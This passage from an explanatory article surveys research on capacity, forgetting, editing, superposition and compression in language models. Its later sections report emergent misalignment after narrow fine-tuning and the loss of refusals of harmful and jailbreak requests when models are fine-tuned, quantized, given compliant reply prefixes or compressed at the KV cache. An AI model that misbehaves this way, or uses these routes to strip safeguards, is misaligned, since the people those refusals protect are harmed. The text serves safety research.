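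Real text has regularities, so a full model can learn those instead of memorising individual texts. As the amount of text approached the models' capacity, their predictions for new text got worse. Once the amount exceeded capacity, those predictions improved rapidly, and the models memorised less about individual texts. One theory, according to Morris and colleagues, is that a model without room to store each text separately has to store what the texts have in common.

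Models are normally overloaded in this sense. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 7 terabytes of text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the model could memorise 3.6 gigabytes, about one two-thousandth of the text. Compression would shrink the text, but not nearly enough to make it fit.

### A collapse that comes from the measurement

The amount a LoRA adapter stores also levels off. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, an adapter with 197,000 parameters stored about 620,000 bits when trained on either 2,048 or 4,096 random sequences, and 653,000 bits when trained on 8,192. Capacity also depended on which weights the adapter changed. Adapters with about 37,000 parameters could store 3.1 bits per parameter when applied to the model's MLP layers and 2.0 when applied to its attention layers.

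One series of tests nevertheless looks like a collapse. An adapter on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, stored 98 per cent of the information in 800 sequences, 93 per cent in 1,600 and 54 per cent in 3,200. At 6,400 sequences, the measured share was zero.

The adapter had learned something that the test did not measure. The underlying model predicts ordinary language, so it gives random tokens a lower probability than an even guess would. Encoding a 704-bit sequence took 1,068 bits before the adapter was trained and about 840 afterwards, but the test counts only reductions below 704 bits. The adapter had used its limited training time to learn that all tokens were equally likely, and had not yet brought any sequence below the cut-off.

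Ordinary fine-tuning may use very little of an adapter's capacity. The same paper trained an adapter with 2.2 million parameters on 2,000 addition problems. At 2 bits per parameter, the adapter could hold over 4 million bits. Supervised training, in which the model learns from the correct answers, stored about 193 bits specific to those problems. A reinforcement learning method, which rewards the model's own correct answers, reached similar accuracy and stored about 57 bits. The model could already solve most additions, so a harder task might use more of the adapter's capacity.

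### Trading old knowledge for new

In *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026), Marek, Cho and colleagues studied when fine-tuning on new material must damage what a model already knows. They trained a model with 6 million parameters on 100 billion tokens, or 17,000 tokens per parameter, which brought it close to saturation. They compared it with a model that had seen only 20 tokens per parameter by fine-tuning both on Spanish and measuring how much English each forgot.

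To protect the English, they used replay, which means training on old material alongside the new. The old material was text the model had generated before fine-tuning. A penalty discouraged changes to the model's predictions on this text, and a coefficient set its strength.

With replay, the lightly trained model improved its Spanish without getting worse at English. The nearly saturated model could not do both. It reached the Spanish target under a weak penalty but forgot a lot of English, and a strong penalty preserved its English but kept it from reaching the target. When Marek and colleagues trained models of different sizes to the same level of English, the larger ones had more room left and forgot less.

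Replay prevents most forgetting when a model has enough capacity for all its tasks. A model with 2 million parameters learned addition, digit reversal, sorting and a second kind of addition, one after another. It kept all four skills with replay, but without it, each new task wiped out the model's accuracy on the earlier ones. The model therefore had enough capacity for all four tasks, and the losses came from training on one task at a time.

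Replay also worked on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a chat model with about a billion parameters. When Marek and colleagues trained it to write Verilog, a language for designing computer chips, replay prevented almost all of the drop in its scores on three tests of science and general knowledge. To get the replay text, they prompted the model with only the marker that opens a document, and it generated text like its original training data.

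As the penalty was weakened, the nearly saturated model got worse at English and better at Spanish, with no reported jump in the trade-off. This is evidence for graceful degradation, but only in average prediction error over large amounts of text. Individual facts could have disappeared abruptly without noticeably changing the average. The experiments also varied the strength of the penalty more finely than the load, and used model size and prediction error as proxies for capacity instead of counting bits. Most of the models had 46 million parameters or fewer.

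The problem may still matter in practice because developers often train small models, which are cheap to run, for a long time. Marek and colleagues cite ratios of up to 60,000 tokens per parameter. A customer who fine-tunes such a model may have to accept that it loses old knowledge, even with replay.

### When the update itself stops working

A sharper failure appears in Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Cell Learning*. Their method adds knowledge to a compressed model without changing its published file. The file stores each weight as one of 16 values, and a small range of nearby values rounds to the same stored one. The method moves each weight only within this range:

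new weight = stored weight + room × tanh(u).

Here "room" is the distance to the nearer end of the range, and training adjusts u. The function tanh always lies between −1 and 1, so the weight can never leave its range. Liu and colleagues used the method to teach a model with 1.7 billion parameters invented facts:

| Facts presented | Share recalled | Weights pushed almost to the end of their room |
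|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 67% | 4% |
| 3,000 | 61% | 42% |
| 10,000 | 35% | 78% |
| 30,000 | 3.7% | 90% |
| 100,000 | 3.6% | 92% |

When trained on 10,000 facts, the model recalled 3,538. With 30,000, it did worse than the 6.5 per cent that guessing common answers would give, so it had effectively learned nothing. If the number of facts recalled had levelled off, the model would still have recalled about 12 per cent. But the load tripled between the two measurements, so the decline might be steep without being abrupt. The rest of the model's knowledge survived. Its perplexity (a measure of prediction error) on unrelated text was 1.8 times the original value with 10,000 facts and 1.9 times with 30,000.

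Liu and colleagues mainly blame the shape of tanh. The curve is almost flat near its ends, so changing u there barely moves the weight, and the training signal fades. Making the curve less steep raised recall of the 10,000 facts from 22–24 per cent to 39 per cent. Presenting each fact in four wordings, with four times as much training in total, raised it to 92 per cent. The available ranges therefore had room for at least 9,000 facts. Even then, the update stored only about 0.003 bits per trainable parameter, hundreds of times less than the 2 bits that Allen-Zhu and Li found. Liu and colleagues tested these remedies on 10,000 facts, so their explanation for the failure at 30,000 is an extrapolation.

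The same method can also run out of room gradually. When Liu and colleagues added several sets of facts in sequence, each set after the first used about a fifth of the remaining room. Replay also helped here. After five later sets, the model retained 85 per cent of what it had learned from the first set, compared with 19 per cent without replay.

In another comparison, they kept the load fixed and taught the same 1.7-billion-parameter model 291 real facts, using either their method or an ordinary LoRA adapter. At their usual learning rate, their method reached 94 per cent recall. The ordinary adapter reached zero, and perplexity on unrelated text rose above 10,000, so the model could no longer produce sensible language. At a fifth of that learning rate, the ordinary adapter learned most of the facts. The collapse came from training steps that were too large, at a load far below any capacity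 limit.

### Repeated edits

Model editing changes individual facts without retraining the model. ROME, a widely used method, calculates a change to one weight matrix that makes the model give a new answer about a subject. MEMIT extends this to many facts and several layers. Developers may want to keep applying such edits for years, so researchers have tested what happens as edits accumulate.

*Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) found two phases with both editing methods. At first, the model slowly forgot earlier edits and got worse at other tasks. Then it abruptly lost all coherence and could no longer recall edited facts or be edited to store new ones. This resembles the collapse of a Hopfield network, whose learning rule also keeps adding to the weights.

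But an abrupt collapse during a long series of edits may be caused by one harmful edit rather than by the number of edits. *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* (2024) showed that a single ROME edit could cause collapse in each of the three models it tested. The harmful edits mostly concerned subjects that were a single common word at the start of the prompt. Applying the same edits in a different order would help distinguish the two causes. If the model still collapses right after the same edit, the number of edits is not the cause.

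Researchers have since developed other editing methods, including R-ROME, a more stable version of ROME, and GRACE, which leaves the model's weights unchanged and stores edits in a separate lookup table. This protects the original model, but Liu and colleagues found that a later edit can displace an earlier one with similar wording. GRACE recalled 91 per cent of their test facts overall, but none of those in two of the eight subject areas.

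The problem remains unsolved in 2026. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) concludes that existing methods either handle only simple memorisation or let the model degrade as edits accumulate. In *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026), a new method scored 67 per cent after 20 edits to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 59 per cent after 40. Losing eight percentage points while the load doubles is closer to graceful degradation than to a threshold, the term the paper uses.

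Storage capacity cannot explain that loss either. If each fact carries about 20 bits, 40 edits add only 800 bits to a model that could hold about 16 billion. The update rule matters at least as much as the amount of information. Training on everything at once produces a plateau when the model is full, and fine-tuning a nearly full model with replay produces a trade-off. An update that changes too many weights, or changes them too much, can cause a collapse while most of the capacity is still free.

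### Stored but out of reach

A model may still hold an answer it no longer gives. Researchers call this spurious forgetting, and Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, worked out how it can happen. They trained a small language model on biographies of two groups of invented people, A and B. For each kind of fact, such as a person's hometown, the answers came from one list for group A and another for group B. They then trained the model only on new people whose answers came from group B's lists.

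Recall of group A collapsed well before the model had learned the new facts. It then partly recovered, although group A never appeared in the training data again, and later declined slowly. When the new people's answers came from both lists, recall of both groups declined slowly without collapsing.

Questions about different people's hometowns have similar representations inside the model. Each training step on a new person therefore shifts the representations of all the old facts in the same direction, toward the new answers. The new answers come to score higher than the correct ones for group A, but the differences between the old facts survive. Language models also rescale their internal representations to a fixed size, so a large common shift makes these differences much smaller. Once the model has to distinguish the new people, the shift interferes, and further training reverses it.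 Changes specific to individual facts keep accumulating and cause the slow decline at the end.

To test this explanation, Palit and colleagues subtracted the average change from the scores of the old answers. The collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained. They also fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B, a published model with a billion parameters, and tracked facts it already knew. Recall of these facts collapsed and then recovered when the model was trained on invented people with random answers, but recall stayed low when it was trained on real products and their manufacturers. The kind of product gives a clue to the manufacturer, so the shared shift remained useful. In both cases, removing the single strongest direction from the change in each weight matrix restored most of the old facts, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect.

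A lack of room cannot explain a collapse that comes before the model has stored many new facts. Yet the collapse in OLMo was deeper and lasted longer when there were four times as many invented people. An experimenter who recorded only the number of new facts and the share of old facts recalled could mistake this effect for a capacity limit. Many facts fail together because the same shift affects them all, much as all the patterns in a Hopfield network face the same level of crosstalk.

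An experimenter can check for lost access by removing the shared direction, or by retraining the model briefly on a few old examples and testing it on others. If facts that were not retrained return, the model had kept them. Neither method creates room in a model that is already full. Palit and colleagues tried removing the direction in only one published model, and only for factual recall, so it might work less well for other kinds of behaviour.

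## Which behaviours does training drop when capacity is short?

Training lowers the loss, which is the model's average prediction error over its training data. When capacity is short, training favours whatever lowers the loss most for the capacity it uses. A behaviour that matters in only one document out of a million hardly affects the average, so a model can lack it and still have a low loss.

### Biographies in web text

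Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, tested this with biographies of invented people. Each gave a birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, all chosen at random, so a model could learn them only by memorising them. They mixed the biographies with ordinary web text and trained models of different sizes on the mixture. They counted a fact as learned if the model completed a sentence about the person exactly.

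When the mixture stayed the same, small models learned almost none of 320,000 biographies. Above a certain size, recall rose quickly to more than 60 per cent. The share of biographies in the training text had a similar threshold, shown here for a model with 70 million parameters:

| Biographies as a share of the training text | Facts recalled |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.4% |
| 25% | 0.8% |
| 30% | 7% |
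| 35% | 28% |
| 40% | 40% |
| 45% | 58% |

These are averages over three seeds. Recall stays flat and then climbs over several steps, which looks more like a break in the slope than a jump. In a model with 410 million parameters and four times as many biographies, recall rose from almost nothing at a 30 per cent share to 80 per cent at a 40 per cent share, but the researchers tested no shares in between.

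More training barely helped below the threshold. At a share of 20 per cent, the smaller model still recalled almost nothing after seeing each biography about 3,000 times. Exact-match scoring doesn't explain the threshold, because the loss on the biographies also changed sharply. The same pattern appeared when the rare material taught a simple skill, calculating the slope of a line through two points.

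### Packing a knapsack

Gu and colleagues compare training to packing a knapsack, where the items with the most value for their size go in first. Each extra bit of capacity used for web text lowers the loss by less than the one before, because the first bits capture common patterns and later bits capture rarer ones. Facts that all appear equally often lower the loss by the same amount per bit. Training therefore leaves the facts out until another bit used for web text would lower the loss by less than a bit used for facts.

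Suppose a model that uses w units of room for web text has a loss of 10,000/w on it, so one more unit lowers the loss by about 10,000/w². The facts need 10 units in total, and each unit of facts lowers the loss by 1. The two values are equal at w = 100. A model with up to 100 units of room therefore stores no facts, the next 10 units all go to facts, and any further room goes to web text again:

| Total room | Room for web text | Share of facts stored | Total loss |
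|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 90 | 0% | 121 |
| 100 | 100 | 0% | 110 |
| 105 | 100 | 50% | 105 |
| 110 | 100 | 100% | 100 |
| 120 | 110 | 100% | 91 |

The total loss falls by 9 to 11 points for every 10 units of room, so a developer who watched only the total would not notice that the facts had gone from absent to complete. Gu and colleagues prove a theorem of the same form, in which the best possible model learns none of the facts below a certain size and all of them once it exceeds that size by the room the facts need. The change looks abrupt when the facts need little room compared with the size of the model. If the training data contains only facts, nothing competes with them, and the amount stored grows with the model until it has stored them all.

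The example also shows how a higher load could cause a collapse. If the number of facts grows while the room stays at 110 units and the facts' share of the training text stays constant, each fact appears less often, so storing it lowers the loss by less. With 10 per cent more facts, the model stores only about half as many as before, and with 21 per cent more it stores none. The facts drop out together because they are equally frequent, much as the patterns in a Hopfield network fail together because they have equal strength.

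Gu and colleagues found something similar in models with 410 million parameters. A model trained on a mixture with all 1.28 million biographies learned almost none of them. One trained with a random 56 per cent of the biographies recalled about 40 per cent of the full set, but one trained with 62.5 per cent recalled almost none. Recall collapsed abruptly under load, but each result comes from a separate model trained from scratch, so no model lost facts it had already learned. Training was also too expensive for the researchers to repeat every experiment with different seeds.

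### Rare items drop out one at a time

Real facts appear at different frequencies, so they don't share a threshold. The theory predicts that the lowest frequency at which a model learns a fact is proportional to 1/M^(a+1), where M is the model's size and a describes how quickly the loss on web text falls as models grow. Gu and colleagues measured an exponent of 1.15 for biographies of varying frequency, while the theory predicted 1.28. At the measured value, a model twice as large can learn facts that are 2.2 times rarer. Three published model families showed a similar trend on questions about Wikipedia topics, with page views used as a proxy for frequency.

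Li also describes a frequency cutoff for each model. The model does not memorise facts that appear less often than this, so it should lose the rarest facts first as its load increases.

A developer can forecast this kind of threshold, at least for facts, by fitting the line to several model sizes and extending it to the next. This requires knowing how often the item appears in the training data. Testing one small model is not enough, because a score of zero doesn't show how close the threshold is.

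When a model lacks an item, its output may not show that anything is missing. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) describes an experiment with 400,000 invented profiles, in which models produced fluent but false profiles of people who appeared too rarely in training. A model that lacked a rare safety behaviour might likewise respond as it does to ordinary requests, usually by helping.

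### Features that share dimensions

A network's capacity can also be measured in dimensions, the numbers a layer uses to describe its input. Researchers often treat each feature, such as whether a text is in French, as a direction in the space of these numbers. A layer with m dimensions can fit only m directions at right angles to each other. In superposition, a layer represents more than m features by letting their directions overlap, which makes the features interfere with each other.

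Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied this in small networks that compress a list of feature values x into fewer numbers h and then reconstruct it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of the weight matrix W is one feature's direction. Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped, b is a list of adjustable constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, which removes some of the interference. Training minimises the sum of the features' squared errors, each multiplied by that feature's importance.

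The network either ignores a feature, stores it in a direction that overlaps with those of other features, or gives it a dimension of its own. The simplest case has two features and one dimension. The weights [1, 0] keep only the first feature, and [0, 1] only the second. The weights [1, −1] keep both, using positive values of h for one and negative values for the other, and cause errors only when both features are present.

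We can calculate which of these three settings has the lowest loss if each feature is present independently, with a strength anywhere between 0 and 1. The first feature has an importance of 1, and the table gives the importance of the second:

| How often each feature is present | Second feature ignored | Both share the dimension | Second feature replaces the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of inputs | below 0.67 | 0.67 to 1.5 | above 1.5 |
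| 30% of inputs | below 0.24 | 0.24 to 4.2 | above 4.2 |
| 10% of inputs | below 0.06 | 0.06 to 17.5 | above 17.5 |

Sharing works better when both features are rare, because they seldom appear together. At each boundary, two settings have the same loss, so the best weights and the errors on individual features jump, but the total loss does not. In the first row, the error on the second feature drops by 60 per cent at an importance of 0.67, and the error on the first rises just enough to cancel the gain.

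Training can drop a feature that is rarer than the others. Elhage and colleagues stored five features in two dimensions, where the features formed a pentagon. When one feature became rare enough, the best arrangement switched to two pairs of opposite directions, which held the other four features and left out the rare one.

They considered it very unclear how much of this applies to real networks, and larger toy models behave differently in one respect. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, trained the same kind of network on 10,000 equally important features, about 50 of them present at a time. In narrow networks, some features had clear directions and others had almost none, although all were statistically identical. As the network got wider, the share of features with clear directions rose continuously to 100 per cent. When some features were rarer than others,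 the rarest were the last to gain clear directions. So each feature was either kept or dropped, but a slightly narrower network would drop only a few more.

### Superposition in language models

Real language models may not drop rare features. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) examined four families of published models with up to about 70 billion parameters, treating each token in the vocabulary as a feature. The models represented far more tokens than they had dimensions, using overlapping directions. The average squared overlap was roughly inversely proportional to the number of dimensions, so halving the dimensions would about double the interference, and the representations would degrade gradually. But a token is a very simple feature, and the result may not extend to something as specific as recognising an unusual kind of dangerous request.

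Sarkar and Deka (2026), in *Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation*, estimated that one layer of Pythia-410M, a small language model, holds about 28,700 features in 1,024 dimensions. They then trained narrower models to imitate it. By their formula, a model with 128 dimensions can keep only about 3,400 of these features. Yet simple classifiers could still detect six broad concepts in its internal state, including legal and medical text, almost as accurately as in the original. Sarkar and Deka conclude that the missing features are mostly fine details that matter little on average, though they did not check individual features. A narrow model might therefore recognise a medical question but miss the detail that makes it dangerous.

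*Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) presents evidence that related features overlap in meaningful ways, which lets a model share information between them. Overlap is therefore not always a sign of overload, since two features might overlap even in a model with spare capacity.

Such overlap could help explain emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, starts to misbehave in unrelated conversations. If two features have overlapping directions, training that strengthens one also tends to strengthen the other. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, by Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, lists feature superposition among the existing explanations, and its experiments with Qwen 2.5 models are consistent with this. The more the internal representations of the training and test prompts overlapped, the more similarly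 fine-tuning shifted them. But each analysis covered only one layer, and a correlation does not show that the overlap caused the misbehaviour.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) provides stronger evidence that shared directions matter. It identifies a small set of directions that existed in the model before fine-tuning. Removing them from the model's internal state throughout fine-tuning cut the share of misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero, while removing the same number of random directions left it at 27.5 per cent. Many behaviours can therefore change together because they depend on the same few directions. The experiment did not require the model to be at capacity, so it supports a shared weak point rather than a capacity limit.

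### Does safety training protect rare behaviours?

Refusals of dangerous requests are probably rare in web text, but developers add many of them in later training, which raises their value in the knapsack. A general rule also takes up little space for the number of cases it covers, so training may keep it even when capacity is short. Exceptions the model must memorise one by one are more like the biographies, since each appears rarely.

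Safety training seems to need little data. In *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026), a Llama 3.1 model gave unsafe answers 2.75 per cent of the time after training on 600 safety examples, 1 per cent after 1,000 and 0.7 per cent after 1,600, with no further gain at 1,800. *SafeMol* (2026) reports that a chemistry model got most of its safety gains from about 2,000 examples, or 0.14 per cent of the size of its main training set. This is likely in part because these models could already recognise many harmful requests. Neither result rules out a threshold. The first series starts at 600 examples, when the model was already safe most of the time, and neither experiment tested whether smaller models need more.

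Adding general training examples can weaken the effect of safety training. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) kept the number of safety examples at 4,000 and increased the number of general ones from 4,000 to 20,000, and the safety gains shrank. The two kinds of examples may have competed for capacity, or the general examples may have pulled the weights in a different direction while the model still had capacity for both. Adding safety data is not a reliable remedy. *DataRx* (2026) found that a larger share of it sometimes made models less safe, possibly because the examples were noisy or covered too few kinds of risk.

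Any protection for safety behaviours also depends on the training loss continuing to measure them. If a customer fine-tunes the model on data without refusals, the model can stop refusing without raising the loss. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) argues from a theory of data compression that further training damages what a model learned from a small dataset far more than what it learned from a large one. Safety datasets are tiny compared with the original training data. In the paper's experiments, training on unsafe examples made safety scores fall quickly at first and then more slowly. The initial fall was faster in larger models, which a shortage of capacity would not explain.

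We can therefore only infer from the biography experiment that models also drop refusals when capacity is short. A direct test would repeat the experiment with a safety rule and a list of rare exceptions. It would vary the size of the model and the share of safety data, and score the rule and each exception separately.

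## What fails first when a model is compressed or damaged?

Compression tests the capacity idea by reducing a model's capacity without adding more behaviours for it to store. *Pruning* removes weights or whole layers, and *quantization* stores each weight with fewer bits.

### Too little room or a damaged solution

A compressed model can fail because it no longer has room for everything it learned, or because the weights it still has were trained to work with others that are gone. Gardner's neuron shows the difference. Suppose it has the weights with the largest possible margin, and we delete the smaller half of them. For random patterns the weights follow a bell curve, so this half makes up only 7 per cent of their total squared size. Deleting it shifts each pattern's distance from the boundary by a random amount, and we can calculate how many outputs become wrong:

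| Load before pruning | Wrong outputs right after pruning | Wrong outputs after ideal retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.01% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 3% | 0% |
| 1.5 | 16% | at most 3.3% |

At a load of 1.0, the remaining half of the weights has just enough capacity for every pattern, but the neuron still makes errors until further training adjusts them. Rounding has a similar effect. At a load of 0.5, some set of +1 and −1 weights stores every pattern, but replacing the best weights with their signs gives about 8 per cent wrong outputs.

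Which weights are removed also matters. López and Kinzel, in *Learning by dilution in a Neural Network*, calculated that a neuron with N random weights can store a number of patterns proportional to N if the right weights are removed and the rest are left unchanged.

Language models can also lose abilities that they still have room to store. Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026), in *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, removed two of the 16 layers of Llama-3.2-1B, a small chat model. It could no longer write correct commands for other programs, and it kept on average about 35 per cent of its original score on six capabilities. Briefly fine-tuning it on a million tokens raised the average to 83 per cent. The smaller model therefore had room for most of what it had lost, although the fine-tuning data resembled the tests and may have inflated the recovered scores.

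### A shared order of failure

Compression mostly acts as damage at first, so the kind of damage might determine what a model loses. Wang and Bagci (2026) tested this in *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression* by damaging eight chat models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, in seven ways each. Four were random: adding noise to the weights, setting weights to zero, silencing neurons and removing layers. The other three were practical compression methods that use sample text to limit the harm. Wanda and SparseGPT prune weights, and GPTQ quantizes them.

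The 16 tasks included adding numbers, naming capitals, copying a nonsense word and answering questions from nine published tests. The models answered in four formats: choosing from a list, writing the bare answer, putting it in a simple JSON template, and writing the answer twice. Wang and Bagci tested more than 1,100 combinations of model and damage, and wrote down their main predictions and pass marks before each test.

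They measured the share c of a task's original score above chance that remained at a damage setting d. One formula described most of the results:

c(d) ≈ exp(−n · h(d)).

The strength h depends on the damage and is the same for every task, while the fragility n depends on the task and its answer format. A task with three times the fragility of another keeps 51 per cent of its score when the other keeps 80 per cent, and 12.5 per cent when the other keeps half. The formula explained 87 to 95 per cent of the variance under noise, zeroing and silencing of neurons, and 70 to 93 per cent under the compression methods.

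Tasks failed in nearly the same order whichever damage the researchers applied. Within a model, the median correlation between two random damages was 0.90, and between compression and random damage it was 0.875. Without the three most robust tasks and the most fragile one, the second figure fell to 0.73, so a few extreme tasks account for only part of the agreement.

The answer format affected fragility as much as the task did. Under random damage, writing an answer twice was about eight times as fragile as choosing it from a list, so when choosing kept 90 per cent of its score, writing twice kept only 43 per cent. In most of these failures the model broke the required template, and most of the malformed outputs still contained the correct answer. Within a task, facts with rare answers failed first. Capital cities that appeared often in a large collection of web text survived more damage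 than those that appeared rarely.

Wang and Bagci then predicted how accurate a compressed model would be on each task. They took n from the random damages and estimated h from the compressed model's scores on four other tasks. The median error was 0.11 to 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.20 to 0.21 when they assumed every task loses the same share. The predictions missed their target of 0.10, but even two random runs of the same damage differed by 0.117.

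The shared order held less well on four tasks with long outputs, such as step-by-step reasoning and programming, where only 10 of 16 combinations of task and model kept roughly the same position under noise and pruning. GPTQ followed each model's own order, but these orders barely agreed between models, with a median correlation of 0.095. The study did not test refusals, which are often longer than the short answers it covers.

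### Why small margins fail first

The best single predictor of how soon a task failed was the intact model's answer margin, the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of the most probable wrong answer. It explained 63 per cent of the variance in the median model. Accuracy before the damage was a weaker predictor in six of seven models, so two tasks with the same accuracy can differ greatly in how much damage they survive.

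Wang and Bagci give a simple explanation. Damage disturbs every margin by a random amount, and an answer survives if its margin is larger than the disturbance. Its chance of survival therefore depends only on the ratio between the two. For this to fit the exponential formula at every level of damage, fragility must be proportional to

μ^(−β),

where μ is the task's typical margin. If damage grows with the variance of the disturbance, β is 2, and a task with half the margin has four times the fragility. When one task keeps 80 per cent of its score, the other then keeps 41 per cent. The measured median was 1.95, but single models ranged from 0.74 to 3.07, and the researchers had already seen the data when they made this comparison.

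A more direct test comes from reward models, which score answers to help train other models. If quantization adds random noise with standard deviation σ to the margin m between two answers' scores, the preferred answer changes with probability Φ(−m/σ). *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) found that six reward models closely followed this curve. In 30 combinations of model and quantization method, at least 89 per cent of the changed decisions had margins below 2σ. The same formula gives the share of units that flip in a Hopfield network's first round of updating. Unlike a Hopfield network, a reward model doesn't feed its decision back into itself, so one flip doesn't cause more.

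Similar patterns appear in models that choose between given options. In *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026), one model gave its top answer a probability below 70 per cent on 16.3 per cent of questions, and these questions accounted for 86 to 100 per cent of the answers that changed. One four-bit version still changed 11 of the 18,125 answers in which the original had at least 90 per cent confidence. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) found that rounding also lowered one model's margins on average, so noise alone may not describe the damage.

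### Is an exponential decline abrupt?

An exponential decline is gradual when plotted against h. Each equal increase in h removes the same fraction of the remaining score, and h has to grow about 22-fold for the score to fall from 90 to 10 per cent of its original value. But h may rise steeply as engineers use fewer bits or remove more weights.

Each bit removed roughly doubles the gap between neighbouring weight values, which quadruples the variance of the rounding error. If a model's score on a task falls exponentially with this variance, and the model keeps 90 per cent of its score at five bits, it keeps 66 per cent at four bits, 19 per cent at three and 0.1 per cent at two. A smooth decline can therefore look abrupt between four and three bits, where most of the 14 compressed models in an earlier comparison collapsed.

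Pruning can hide the damage in a similar way, because it usually removes the least important weights first. If weights follow a bell curve, the smallest half contains 7 per cent of their total squared size, the smallest 80 per cent contains 35 per cent, and the smallest 90 per cent contains 56 per cent. This may help explain why accuracy in *Breaking the Compression Barrier* (2026) hardly changed over a wide range of pruning and then dropped steeply. In one comparison, however, the extra weights missing from a collapsed model, relative to a working one, came mainly from two types of component, so losing a few critical parts may also cause a steep drop.

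Removing whole layers is coarser still. In experiments by Dhoka and colleagues, Llama-3.2-1B kept at least three quarters of its score on function calling, the task of writing commands, after losing one layer, but scored zero after losing two. Because there is no step between removing one layer and removing two, this drop cannot show whether the underlying change is continuous.

*Phase Transitions in Neural Networks Pruning* (2026) comes closer to testing capacity because it fine-tunes networks after pruning, which lets the remaining weights adapt. It reports a sharp loss of performance whose scaling fits a continuous transition. Both this result and the exponential law describe averages, so individual answers could still change abruptly.

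### Refusals in quantized models

The usual checks on a compressed model may miss a drop in how often it refuses harmful requests. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared 51 combinations of model and number format, using six models with up to about 7 billion parameters. It measured the quality of ordinary answers, mainly by their similarity to reference texts, and separately tested whether the models refused harmful requests. A combination counted as a "hidden danger" if quality fell by no more than 2 percentage points while refusals fell by at least 10.

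Nine combinations met this definition, with refusal rates falling by 12 to 68 points. In the worst case, a four-bit version of Llama-3.2-1B scored 8 points higher on quality, but its refusal rate fell by 68 points. No human checked the labels. A second AI judge relabelled 11,470 items and agreed with the first on 90 per cent of them, and all nine combinations still counted as hidden dangers.

The results for each format show why the number of bits is a poor measure of load:

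| Format | Models tested | Hidden dangers | Largest change in refusals, by the first AI judge's count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 (8 bits) | 4 | 0 | 3 points |
| Q4_K_M (4 bits) | 6 | 0 | 3 points |
| Q3_K_S (3 bits) | 6 | 1 | 8 points |
| Q2_K (2 bits) | 6 | 1 | 16 points |
| AWQ (4 bits) | 5 | 3 | 57 points |
| GPTQ (4 bits) | 6 | 4 | 51 points |

Two of the four-bit formats caused far larger losses than the two-bit format. If too little storage capacity were the main cause, the two-bit models should have lost the most.

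*Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) compared real rounding errors with random errors of the same size. Four-bit Llama-3.2-3B complied with jailbreak prompts 10.3 points less often than the original. Four-bit Qwen2.5-3B continued into harmful content 6.2 points more often than the original when Kaya forced it to begin a reply with a few compliant words. Random errors also shifted the models' behaviour in both directions, but their average effect was close to zero.

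Kaya then multiplied the real rounding error by factors from −1, its mirror image, to 2. Behaviour changed almost in proportion, by 7.2 points per unit of error in Llama and 4.6 in Qwen, with no sign of a threshold in the range he tested. Half the real error made Llama 5.8 points less compliant, although its average prediction error barely changed. The direction of the rounding error mattered as well as its size, so results for one compressed version may not hold for another version of the same model.

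A much sharper loss appears when engineers compress a model's KV cache instead of its weights. The cache stores intermediate results for the text so far, which attention uses to choose the next token. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou, 2026) measured what share of a model's original refusals turned into compliance when the cache was stored at fewer bits. Gemma-2-9B lost 0.8 per cent of its refusals at three bits and 91.8 per cent at two. Qwen-2.5-7B lost 90 per cent at four bits, while Llama-3.1 lost only 1.7 per cent at three. Mistral-7B lost 15 per cent at four bits, while its perplexity on ordinary text rose by only 3 per cent.

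This collapse is abrupt on the scale of bits, but the weights stayed at full precision, so their storage capacity did not change. Xu and colleagues attribute the sharpness to narrow refusal margins in models that concentrate refusal in a few internal directions. Random noise cannot fully explain the loss, because noise that is as likely to strengthen a refusal as to weaken it can turn at most half of the refusals into compliance. A loss of 92 per cent requires either a consistent shift towards compliance or output so damaged that the judge mistook it for compliance.

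### Refusals in pruned models

For pruning, Elluru, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models*, report a sharp transition between 30 and 50 per cent of weights removed. They tested a 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA, which answers questions about images, on 420 harmful inputs. Unlike a simple count of refusals, their scoring separated coherent refusals from incoherent output. The last column adds the share of refusals among coherent replies:

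| Weights removed | Coherent refusal | Incoherent output | Compliance | Refusals among coherent replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 39.0% | 0% | 61.0% | 39% |
| 10% | 37.0% | 1.4% | 61.6% | 38% |
| 20% | 35.6% | 2.1% | 62.3% | 36% |
| 30% | 31.7% | 3.8% | 64.4% | 33% |
| 50% | 22.0% | 22.0% | 56.1% | 28% |

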